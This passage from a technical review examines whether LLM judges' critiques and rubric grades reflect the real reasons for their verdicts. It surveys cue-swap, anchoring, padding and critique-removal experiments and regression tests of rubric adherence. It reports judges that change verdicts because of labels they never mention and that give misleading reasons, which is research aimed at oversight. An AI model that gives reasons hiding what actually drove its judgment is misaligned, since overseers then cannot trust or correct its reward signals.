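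CLoud beat ordinary reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. The gain may come from training on the large model's critiques, which the ordinary reward models didn't receive, so it doesn't show that the reward head relies on the reasons in the critique.

Two other results are more directly relevant to the swap, but they support different conclusions. When Ankner and colleagues trained the head on the large model's critiques and then had it score answers using the smaller model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small version and 3.03 for the large one. If the head ignored the critiques, changing which model wrote them should have had little effect. The text therefore seems to affect the score, though the head may be responding to a critique's style or length rather than its reasons. The two training runs also changed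 the layers beneath the head, which may have contributed to the drop.

On the other hand, new critiques of the same answer seem to change CLoud's score very little. Ankner and colleagues had CLoud write up to 16 critiques per answer and averaged the scores. Accuracy rose by at most 0.70 points on reasoning tasks and did not improve on others. Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt CLoud on Gemma-2-27B and found that averaging over eight critiques added 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attribute the small gain to CLoud's scores barely varying even when its critiques changed a lot. The head may base its score mostly on the answer. Alternatively, the eight critiques may have expressed the same opinion in different words, in which case only a critique with the opposite opinion would fairly test whether critiques affect the score.

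*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Critic-RM, a method developed at Meta that has the same final step but needs no stronger model as a teacher. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a preference pair only if the answer people preferred has the higher average score. The model then merges the remaining critiques into summaries, or rates them so the researchers can keep the best. Training focuses on writing critiques at first and gradually shifts to predicting preferences. Yu and colleagues report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than standard reward models and language-model judges.

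The 1-to-10 scores are only used to filter the training data. The final score comes from the scalar head, so an overseer cannot read it off the critique as they could with DeepSeek-GRM. The filter also only checks that the critique picks the better answer, so a critique passes even if it praises that answer for its bullet points rather than its accuracy.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a similar model for prompts with images. Its scoring head also takes the prompt, the answer and the critique as input. The model learned to write critiques from the reasons human annotators gave for their ratings. Training directly on the annotators' short notes brought little improvement, so the researchers used enriched versions. The head could still score the answer on grounds other than the critique.

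### Verdicts computed from the notes alone

A developer can prevent the score from depending directly on the answers. One model examines the answers and records notes, and a program or a second model then produces the score from those notes without access to the answers. Replacing the notes with ones that support a different result therefore changes the score. At least when a program does the scoring, this design guarantees that the score is consistent with the notes.

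The guarantee does not cover how the notes were produced. A judge that favors an answer for its length can record generous notes on its accuracy. If the notes are free text, the judge can also write "clearly the better answer", and a second model may copy that verdict and ignore everything else. Experimenters test such designs by fixing the notes before scoring begins. Developers can limit the problem by restricting what the notes may contain, and a rubric with yes-or-no grades is about as restrictive as possible.

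### Who writes a rubric

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that graders can apply independently and reproducibly. It distinguishes *analytic* rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from *atomic* rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics work best for checking whether an answer follows instructions and gets facts right, because a grader can usually tell whether it meets a word limit or names the right drug.

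In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Each prompt has its own rubric. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both working from the prompt and a reference answer. A rubric has seven or eight criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

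They also compared criteria from different writers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians had written criteria. A policy trained with the physicians' criteria scored 34.8% on held-out conversations, compared with 35.9% for one trained with criteria that a model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for one trained with criteria that the model wrote without them. The writer's knowledge of the right answer seems to have mattered more than whether the writer was human. A policy trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings, with no rubric or reference answer, scored 23.9%.

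Other developers derive criteria from comparisons. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model writes the criteria that best explain why one answer beat another, and the researchers keep them only if a judge using them picks the same winner. These criteria are guesses at an annotator's reasons, and a wrong guess can still reproduce the verdict. If the longer answer won, for example, a criterion that favors detail may lead the judge to the same winner as the annotator's actual reason would.

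Several papers describe safeguards that also help an overseer. *QUBRIC* (2026) instructs the model that writes the criteria to test one thing per criterion and to include every detail the grader needs, so that grading doesn't depend on the grader's own knowledge. An overseer can check a grade on "gives a dose of about 150" by reading the answer, but needs medical knowledge to check a grade on "gives a safe dose". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models draft a checklist for the same question, then merges the drafts by keeping the items that most of them share. It also checks that the reference answer passes every essential item, because an item that the reference answer fails is wrong or unnecessary.

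### From grades to a score

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade each criterion separately, as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed formula then combines the grades:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is a grade and w is its weight. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall counts as met when the answer avoids the mistake.

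Some developers give penalties a negative weight instead. Others replace the yes-or-no grade with the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that this adds little information when the judge is confident, because the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1.

An overseer can find some defects just by reading a rubric. In one medical rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print, a pitfall criterion is met when the response "does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too fast. Under the formula that gives pitfalls a weight of +0.9, a judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. The judge may well have understood what the writer meant, but muddled wording may be one reason that removing all the pitfalls from training left the policy's HealthBench score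 unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest another reason, that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes worth penalizing.

### Tracing a score to one wrong grade

The following invented example uses four of the same rubric's seven criteria, with their printed weights. A doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the deficit quickly can cause harm.

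Answer P explains that doctors normally begin with a partial correction of about 150 mEq. It then argues that this patient is too ill to wait and should get all 780 mEq in four hours. Answer Q names the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | P, judge's grade | P, correct grade | Q, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the deficit formula | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
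| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows that the calculation gives 780 mEq | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 17 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 12/17 = 0.71 | 14/17 = 0.82 |

P wins by 1.00 to 0.82, and training would push the policy towards answers like P. An overseer alarmed by this result can first redo the sum, which is correct. They can then read the criteria, which seem reasonable, and check P against each of its four grades. The second grade is wrong, because P mentions 150 mEq but recommends 780. Correcting that grade lowers P's score by 5/17, to 0.71, and Q wins.

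The overseer still doesn't know why the judge made the mistake. The judge may have matched the number 150 without regard to the sentence around it, or it may have given P a higher grade for its confident tone. If the number caused the mistake, a more precise criterion would help, such as one that asks for the final recommended dose. If the tone caused it, every grade the judge has given to a confident answer is suspect. The overseer could ask the judge to explain the grade, but the explanation would be another critique that may not reflect what produced the grade. The overseer would learn more by deleting P's mention of 150 mEq and having the judge grade P again.

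A rubric lets overseers inspect the criteria, the grades and, when a program combines the grades, the formula it uses. The judge's reasons for grading a criterion as met remain hidden inside the model, but less is hidden than with a single score for the whole answer. A rubric with four criteria replaces that score with four unexplained grades on narrow questions, and a person can check each grade against the text.

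The trace also shows a weakness in the formula. Even with correct grades, P earns 0.71 for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for this problem, in which an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One alternative it describes is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If the second and third criteria formed such a group with their combined weight of 9, P would drop to 8/17, or 0.47. An overseer can find and fix such a fault because the formula is written down.

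### When the judge combines the grades itself

Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge combine the criteria. The judge receives the answer and the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This version produced the best policies overall. The researchers call fixed weights more interpretable and easier to control but hard to tune and sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice to developers.

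The two versions can use the same rubric, but they differ greatly in what an overseer can audit. If the judge gave only an overall score and wrongly gave answer P a 9, the overseer would have no list of grades in which to find the mistake. The rubric would show what the judge was told to assess but not how it scored the answer, and the judge could have given the 9 for something that no criterion mentions.

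The rubric weights may matter less than they appear to. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics without importance labels, it scored 38.8% on HealthBench, slightly above the 37.2% it scored with them. A policy trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. An overseer with limited time might do better to look for missing criteria than to argue over the weights.

The rubric judge in *OpenRubrics* also makes the final decision itself. To create training data, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a language model a prompt with better and worse answers. The model wrote two kinds of criteria: *hard rules*, which the prompt states outright, and *principles*, which are general qualities that set the better answer apart. The researchers discarded criteria that led a judge to pick the worse answer. They then trained one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and another to pick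 the better of two answers, given the rubric as input.

One of their cases shows the benefit. A prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Answer A is a single paragraph, while answer B has more than one and includes what looks like a quiz question. Two judges without rubrics chose B for its detail, and one of them wrote that both answers were within the limit. The paragraph limit was one of the rubric's eight criteria. The rubric judge chose A and pointed out that B broke the limit, which anyone can verify by counting paragraphs.

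*OpenRubrics* overstates what its design shows when it concludes that the judgment is explicitly grounded in the criteria. The judge sees both answers and outputs a choice without having to grade each criterion or follow a formula. It could choose A because B is incoherent, but cite the paragraph limit because the rubric supplied it. In terms of the swap, this is a critique-first judge whose critique includes a checklist, and replacing that checklist may not change the verdict.

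One advantage of the rubrics over DeepSeek-GRM's principles is that the model writing the rubrics is given only the prompt, so it can't tailor the criteria to an answer it already prefers.

### The case for lists and the case for free critiques

Supporters of rubrics argue that they tie the reward to items people can check. Gunjal and colleagues contrast them with preference-trained reward models, which tend to pick up length, formatting and annotators' quirks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimization. Rubrics also make it easier to use a small, cheap judge. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes compare practitioner-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. A rubric improved the accuracy of every judge, and the smallest judges gained most.

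Critics reply that a list covers only what its writer foresaw. *Rubricon* (2026) warns that machine-written rubrics can omit relevant qualities or include generic and misdirected criteria, making judgments less accurate. When Gunjal and colleagues used one general list for every prompt, the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each prompt, because the list missed particular requirements and common errors. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed rubrics did not approximate complex reward functions well.

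A comparison in *OpenRubrics* suggests that rubrics can help or hurt a judge, depending on the task. Giving a commercial judge a rubric raised its accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on a benchmark of precise instructions, where the prompt states most of the criteria. On ordinary chat, where quality is harder to itemize, a rubric lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

Suppose that answer Q, with its correct dose of 150 mEq, also invented a drug interaction and told the doctor to stop the patient's heart medicine. None of the four criteria covers this, so Q would keep its 0.82. A judge writing a free critique could object to the invented interaction. But the objection might not lower the score, since a judge with the answers in its input can note a fault and then disregard it when scoring. A rubric writer could add a criterion such as "contains no other serious error". The formula would then lower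 Q's score by a set amount, but only if the judge caught the error, and the grade on that criterion would be as hard to explain as a single score for a whole answer.

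## Experiments that change a cue or remove the critique

Researchers mostly test whether a critique gives the real reasons for a verdict by running cue experiments, in which they change an irrelevant detail but not the answers. Fewer experiments remove or alter the critique itself, although these test more directly whether the critique affects the verdict.

### Swapping labels on the same two answers

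Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six judges pairs of answers with made-up labels. They took 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers that explain things in simple language, and 100 from LitBench, a set of short creative pieces. Below the two answers, the prompt gave one sentence about each, for instance that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. Other labels gave the answer's source or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. The judge picked an answer and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the answers unchanged, and asked again.

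They report the *cue acknowledgment rate*, which is the percentage of written reasons that refer to the label, and the *verdict shift rate*. They define the second as the percentage of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but they calculate the net change in how often the judge chooses an answer. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller earlier study, shows the difference. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 times in 100 when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42 times when it was labeled 1950. This is a shift of 30 points, so at least 30 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models tested in that study, mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

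The table gives the 2026 LitBench results for three kinds of label. Each cell shows the shift, in percentage points, towards the piece labelled as recent, human-written or by an educated author, followed by the acknowledgment rate.

| Judge | Date | Human or AI source | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
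| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs depended on which piece had the 2025 label, and the reasons it gave never mentioned a date. With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could be chance, but many of the observed shifts are far too large for that.

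On ELI5, GPT-4o again shifted by 30 points on date, and its reasons did not mention the date. It also favoured a "human expert" over an unknown source by 18 points and a "human author" by 7, and its reasons mentioned neither label. Two other judges often referred to labels. Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the date 57% of the time, yet it still shifted by 32 points. Gemma 3 27B's mentioned it 46% of the time, and it shifted by 37. An overseer reading those reasons would at least have learned that dates were a factor. On LitBench, the same two judges' reasons almost never mentioned the date, although their shifts were nearly as large.

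A mention doesn't show that a label mattered, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. For gender, no judge mentioned the label and no shift exceeded 6 points. If a label has no effect, an accurate account of the verdict leaves it out, so both papers' description of the ideal judge as one that rarely shifts but acknowledges the cue can't be quite right. An overseer needs to know the acknowledgment rate among the verdicts that changed, and the overall rate shows that only when it is zero.

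### What an unmentioned label proves

If swapping the labels reverses a verdict, the labels helped cause it, and stated reasons that omit them are incomplete. Those reasons may still have affected the verdict.

Suppose a judge scores two answers on their merits, then adds 0.5 to the score of whichever has the newer date. Answer A is ahead by 0.3 because it is clearer. If A has the newer date, it wins by 0.8, and the critique "A is clearer" is true and gives part of the reason it won. If B has the newer date, B wins by 0.2, and the critique has to cite some other merit to justify the choice. If A had been ahead by 0.9, it would have won whichever answer had the newer date, because the bonus can only reverse a lead smaller than 0.5.

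To test whether clarity affected the score, an experimenter has to change the clarity of the answers, as *RewardExplainer* does by editing them. Swapping dates can reveal a reason the critique left out, but it can't test whether the reasons the critique gives affected the score.

The setup also limits how far the results of these two studies generalize to other critiques. Their prompt requires the judge to state its choice before explaining it, and a judge that writes its critique first might do better. The prompt also includes instructions to be brief and to consider correctness and clarity, which give the judge little reason to mention a date.

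A date can be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, so a judge that can't check the facts might reasonably rely on the label. That could justify some of the shift on ELI5, but it is a weak justification on LitBench. It doesn't justify leaving the label unmentioned on either dataset, because even a reasonable use of it would be worth mentioning.

### Tests on newer judges

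GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024 and are much less capable than the models developers can use as judges in late 2026. Tests on newer models mostly measure whether verdicts change, and provide little evidence of whether the critiques explain why.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed eight LLM judges 20 fixed texts, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a certain score. They chose that score at random from those below the passing mark of 4 out of 5. The note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.71 and its share of passing verdicts by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed, so susceptibility to the note doesn't simply rise or fall with a model's ability.

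The judges could not know that the earlier score was random, and a person might also take it seriously. The note also gave the attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. But in the numerical test, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to disregard the note reduced the shift. This suggests that putting the reasoning first does not by itself protect a verdict from a cue.

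*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) covers more recent judges, which decide whether content is safe under a written policy. Adding irrelevant metadata to the policy reversed 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on 200 items, 5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and smaller shares for a Claude Haiku and a Gemini Flash model. Across the four judges, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and 8 from unsafe to safe. Random variation would change verdicts in both directions about equally, so the metadata probably made the policy seem stricter.

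These effects are much smaller than 71 points, but the cues and tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that judges have improved. Cues don't always affect the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. Other cues should affect it. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges check a system's decision on whether two records describe the same thing. Changing the displayed decision changed the scores of most pairs, and stronger judges' scores changed more. Some of that change is appropriate, because the decision is what the judges have to check.

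### Recording evidence before scoring

In training, the policy usually can't attach a date or an earlier score to its answers, but it can make them longer or more confident. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested length and confidence, along with labels, on pairs of summaries of the same document. The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, and they were about equally good. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

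Each judge worked under three protocols. The plain prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt adds an instruction to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first protocol, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge works in steps:

1. It writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
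2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, which it may no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores, gives a verdict and justifies it by referring to the notes.

The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. The ranges below cover the five judges.

| Protocol | Ties, no labels shown | Verdicts that moved to the padded summary | Verdicts that moved to the confident summary | Critiques whose wording fits the padding |
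|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 4–11% | 4–11% | 30–55% |
| Criteria | 71–84% | 9–14% | 8–14% | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 15–26% |

The judges were easier to sway when the prompt named the criteria than when it was plain. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit under headings such as fluency. Padding could similarly pass for completeness. In the last column, the overseer reads praise for a summary's detail even though the added text contains no new detail. This critique is misleading, but it at least points towards length, whereas a critique that doesn't mention a date label gives no hint that the label mattered. An overseer who repeatedly sees "more detailed" can delete the redundant sentences and ask for a new verdict.

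The paper says that judges under this protocol write notes and scores before deciding, but the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the criteria result shows the effect of listing criteria in a prompt and doesn't show that reasoning through them does harm.

Having the judge write down evidence first seems to help a great deal, but part of the gain may come from ties. A judge that calls nine pairs in ten a tie has few preferences that padding could change. The human check found that ties were usually the right answer here, but an overseer would also want to know whether the evidence-first judge still notices when one summary is better. The researchers ran comparisons against plainly worse summaries, which the judges nearly always rejected, but they don't report those results separately for each protocol.

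The evidence lock is also weaker than its name implies, because it only adds strict instructions to a critique-first judge. The printed prompt instructs the judge to score from its notes alone but still includes the document, both summaries and their labels, so the judge could base its score on a summary's length.

The label results are harder to interpret and deserve less weight than those for padding and tone. Without labels, Gemma 2 9B under the plain prompt chose the first summary 540 times in 1,000. It chose the first summary all 1,000 times when labels credited that summary to a language model and the second to an older summarizing program, and 800 times when the researchers reversed the labels. The other four judges also moved towards the first summary under both labellings. When the two summaries were identical but labelled differently, the judges declared a tie at least 976 times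 in 1,000. The labels evidently affected the judges' choices, but a simple preference for one label doesn't explain the results.

In another test, judges gave a verdict while seeing reversed labels and then learned the correct ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time under the plain prompt, 76% to 82% under the criteria prompt, and 5% to 22% under the evidence-first protocol.

These results come from one task and small models that were already dated in 2026, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But the differences between protocols on padding and tone go in the same direction for all five judges, so the protocol seems worth trying on stronger judges.

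### Taking the critique away

If a critique contributes to a verdict, removing the critique should change how judges behave. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 judges under two prompts, one asking for an explanation followed by a verdict and the other for the verdict alone.

The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judges compare every pair twice, once in each order. A judge is *unstable* on a pair if its two verdicts disagree. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard set is closer to training, where a judge compares answers from a single policy.

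| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less stable without an explanation, though often only slightly. On hard pairs, seven became less stable and six more stable. Feng and colleagues call explicit reasoning a necessary check for clear-cut comparisons, which is too strong when three of the 13 judges were exceptions. Writing the explanation evidently affects the stability of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B. Removing it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model also reasons before it writes its visible reply, and a prompt that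 forbids an explanation may not stop that reasoning.

Stability is also an indirect measure of what an overseer wants to know. A judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly stable with or without a critique, even if its critiques never mentioned length. Two prompts could also produce equally unstable judgments while picking different winners on many pairs. A more direct test would count the pairs on which removing the critique changed the winner.

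In the same study, a judge's instability fell by 16.1% when it wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers. The same limitation applies to this result, which at first seems to conflict with the finding that criteria made judges easier to sway. A fixed rubric stops a judge from changing its standards between pairs, but the judge can still reward padding under the same heading every time.

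### Shortening, editing and replacing the critique

Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short and force an answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) does this with general reasoning models, and the method would carry over to judges that write a critique first. Let p_k be the probability of the model's answer when the model has only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The measure is

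causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 after its full critique. If it would give A 0.50 after a shortened critique, that cut contributes about 0.14 to the average. If it would already give A 0.94, the cut contributes about 0.0002, and the missing text made almost no difference to the verdict.

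Where an experimenter cuts the critique affects what the experiment can show. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that write their reasoning before the verdict and reach a decision during that reasoning, so the verdict only restates it. An experimenter who examines only the verdict will find that the judge is confident but won't learn when it decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that some general models decide even earlier, before they write any reasoning.

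A large effect from shortening is also ambiguous. *CRoS* (2026) objects that cutting text removes information as well as reasoning. If a judge needs the result of a long sum and the cut comes before it, the judge has to guess, and its verdict may change regardless of the role the rest of the critique played. Training on such a measure makes the problem worse. *CRoS* reports that models then tend to put less useful information in their reasoning, so their answers are closer to guesses and more likely to change after any cut. A related measure inserts mistakes into the reasoning and rewards the model when its answer changes. Models trained on that measure explored less and corrected their own errors less.

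Editing a critique avoids some of this, because the text keeps its length and form. *Judging the Justification* (2026) made several kinds of edit to 2,000 judgments, but to test a system that scores critiques, not to see whether the judge's verdict would change. A soundness score caught 90.5% of the critiques with invented evidence, 30.4% of those with the reasons supporting the verdict removed, and only 1% of those with the verdict reversed but the reasons unchanged. The last figure is low because reversing the verdict makes a critique inconsistent but leaves its reasons as sound as before. An overseer who checks only whether each statement is true would pass these critiques too.

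Replacing the original critique with one that argues the opposite, as described earlier, would be a cleaner test of whether the reasons matter. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a version of this test for a judge that reasons in vectors instead of words. The researchers change one criterion in a rubric so that it favours a particular answer, and record the reasoning the judge produces. They then restore the original rubric, replay the recorded reasoning, and measure how far the odds between the two verdicts move at eleven points from start to finish. As a control, they repeat the process with a rubric that rewords the criterion without changing its meaning. If the reworded version moved the odds as much, the criterion's meaning could not explain the shift.

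The same procedure would work with written critiques, and an experimenter who only counted changed verdicts would not need access to the model's internal state. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for the kind of judge that developers use as a reward model. In the closest result, CLoud's accuracy dropped when its scoring head received another model's critiques, but those critiques did not argue for the other side.

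## Statistical tests of whether verdicts follow the criteria

When a judge grades answers on several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, an overseer can check whether the two are consistent by measuring how well the grades predict the verdicts. A few thousand judgments are enough, and nobody has to edit an answer or a prompt. Because this tests only consistency, a judge can pass with wrong grades or poorly chosen criteria, so researchers have also begun to test the grades and the rubrics themselves.

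### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure they call *schematic adherence*. They fit an equation that predicts a judge's verdict from its own grades:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

The regression picks the weights b that make the errors as small as possible. The share of variance that the grades explain is then

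R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the verdicts)

R² is 1 if the verdict is always the same weighted sum of the grades, and 0 if the grades don't help predict it. Because a judge might combine its grades in a more complicated way, Feuer and colleagues also fit an equation that includes the squares and pairwise products of the grades, and use whichever equation fits better.

They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each judge grades a model's answer against a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considers how much each criterion matters for the task and gives an overall verdict. Every grade and verdict is one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

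| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

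The more flexible equation, which includes squares and products, explains only two to four points more, so those terms account for little of the gap. An overseer who read the five grades DeepSeek-R1-32B gave with reasoning off would have almost no idea which verdict followed, although both appear in the same output.

### What else could lower the figure

R² can be low even when a judge's verdicts follow its grades, if the verdicts vary little. R² compares the errors with the spread of the verdicts, so if a judge nearly always prefers the baseline, even small errors can lower R² considerably. With an error variance of 0.2, R² is 0.8 if the verdicts have a variance of 1, and 0.2 if they have a variance of 0.25. A narrow range of verdicts probably doesn't fully explain the results here, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B judged the same set of models in one of the settings, yet the unexplained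 variance was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek may have used fewer of the five labels, so an overseer should ask for the spread of the verdicts along with R².

Failed parsing could also lower R², but not by enough to explain the lowest figures. When the program could not find a score in a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened to 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores and to between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setting. If a judge's verdicts followed perfectly from its grades and averaged out at a tie, turning 15% of them into ties at random would lower R² from 1 to 0.85, still far above 0.1.

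Random error could lower R² more. A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair when run twice, and a regression can't explain random variation. But the judge writes its grades before its verdict, so if one run happens to produce a high grade for correctness, the verdict should shift with it. Only randomness that enters after the grades lowers R². This is still an inconsistency, but it is less worrying than a hidden preference because random errors, unlike a preference, tend to cancel over many answers. To separate the two, an overseer could run the judge several times on each pair and repeat the regression on the averages. If R² stayed low, something other than chance would be affecting the verdicts without appearing in the grades.

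The prompt also instructs the judge to weight the criteria differently for each task, but the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose a judge grades correctness and style, and the two grades are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It decides coding prompts by correctness alone and poems by style alone. If half the prompts are of each kind, the best-fitting regression gives each criterion a weight of one half, and R² is only 0.5, even though the verdicts always follow from the grades.

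The Arena-Hard Auto results limit how much a judge's shifting weights can explain. If the two grades in the example had a correlation of 0.93, it would hardly matter which one the judge used, and R² would be about 0.97. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. These correlations are averaged over the four judges, so DeepSeek-R1-32B's own may be lower. If they are even roughly as high, shifting weights can't explain an R² of 0.1.

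*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up, uses four judges from the same families and restates the earlier R² range of 0.10 to 0.74, so it doesn't independently replicate the result or extend it to newer judges. The paper attributes all the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric, although noise and parsing could account for some of it. All four judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, and R² varies so much between them that an overseer would have to run the regression on the judge in use.

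The problem isn't visible in the benchmark's published rankings. When verdicts are converted into a rating for each model, as is usual, the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues object that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Pooling hundreds of verdicts for each model also cancels random error, which is legitimate if the aim is to rank models. But in training, the policy learns from scores on individual answers, so the overseer of a reward model needs the lower figure from before the conversion.

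### Criteria that rise and fall together

The high correlations suggest that the judges made one overall assessment of each answer and repeated it for all five criteria. Some of ArmoRM's named scores overlap in a similar way.

Two less damaging explanations are possible. The models under test ranged from GPT-4 down to one with 125 million parameters, and a very weak model's answers really are worse in most respects. The prompt also links correctness to conciseness by telling the judge that short answers typically score higher on both. The test suggested earlier for ArmoRM's heads, which inserts one factual error into an answer, would avoid both problems.

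Whatever the cause, five grades that move together contain little more information than one. They also make the regression weights unreliable, for the same reason that overlap between ArmoRM's heads makes a breakdown by attribute arbitrary. This doesn't affect R², so an overseer can trust the overall fit more than the weights showing which criterion mattered.

### When the rubric does not pick a winner

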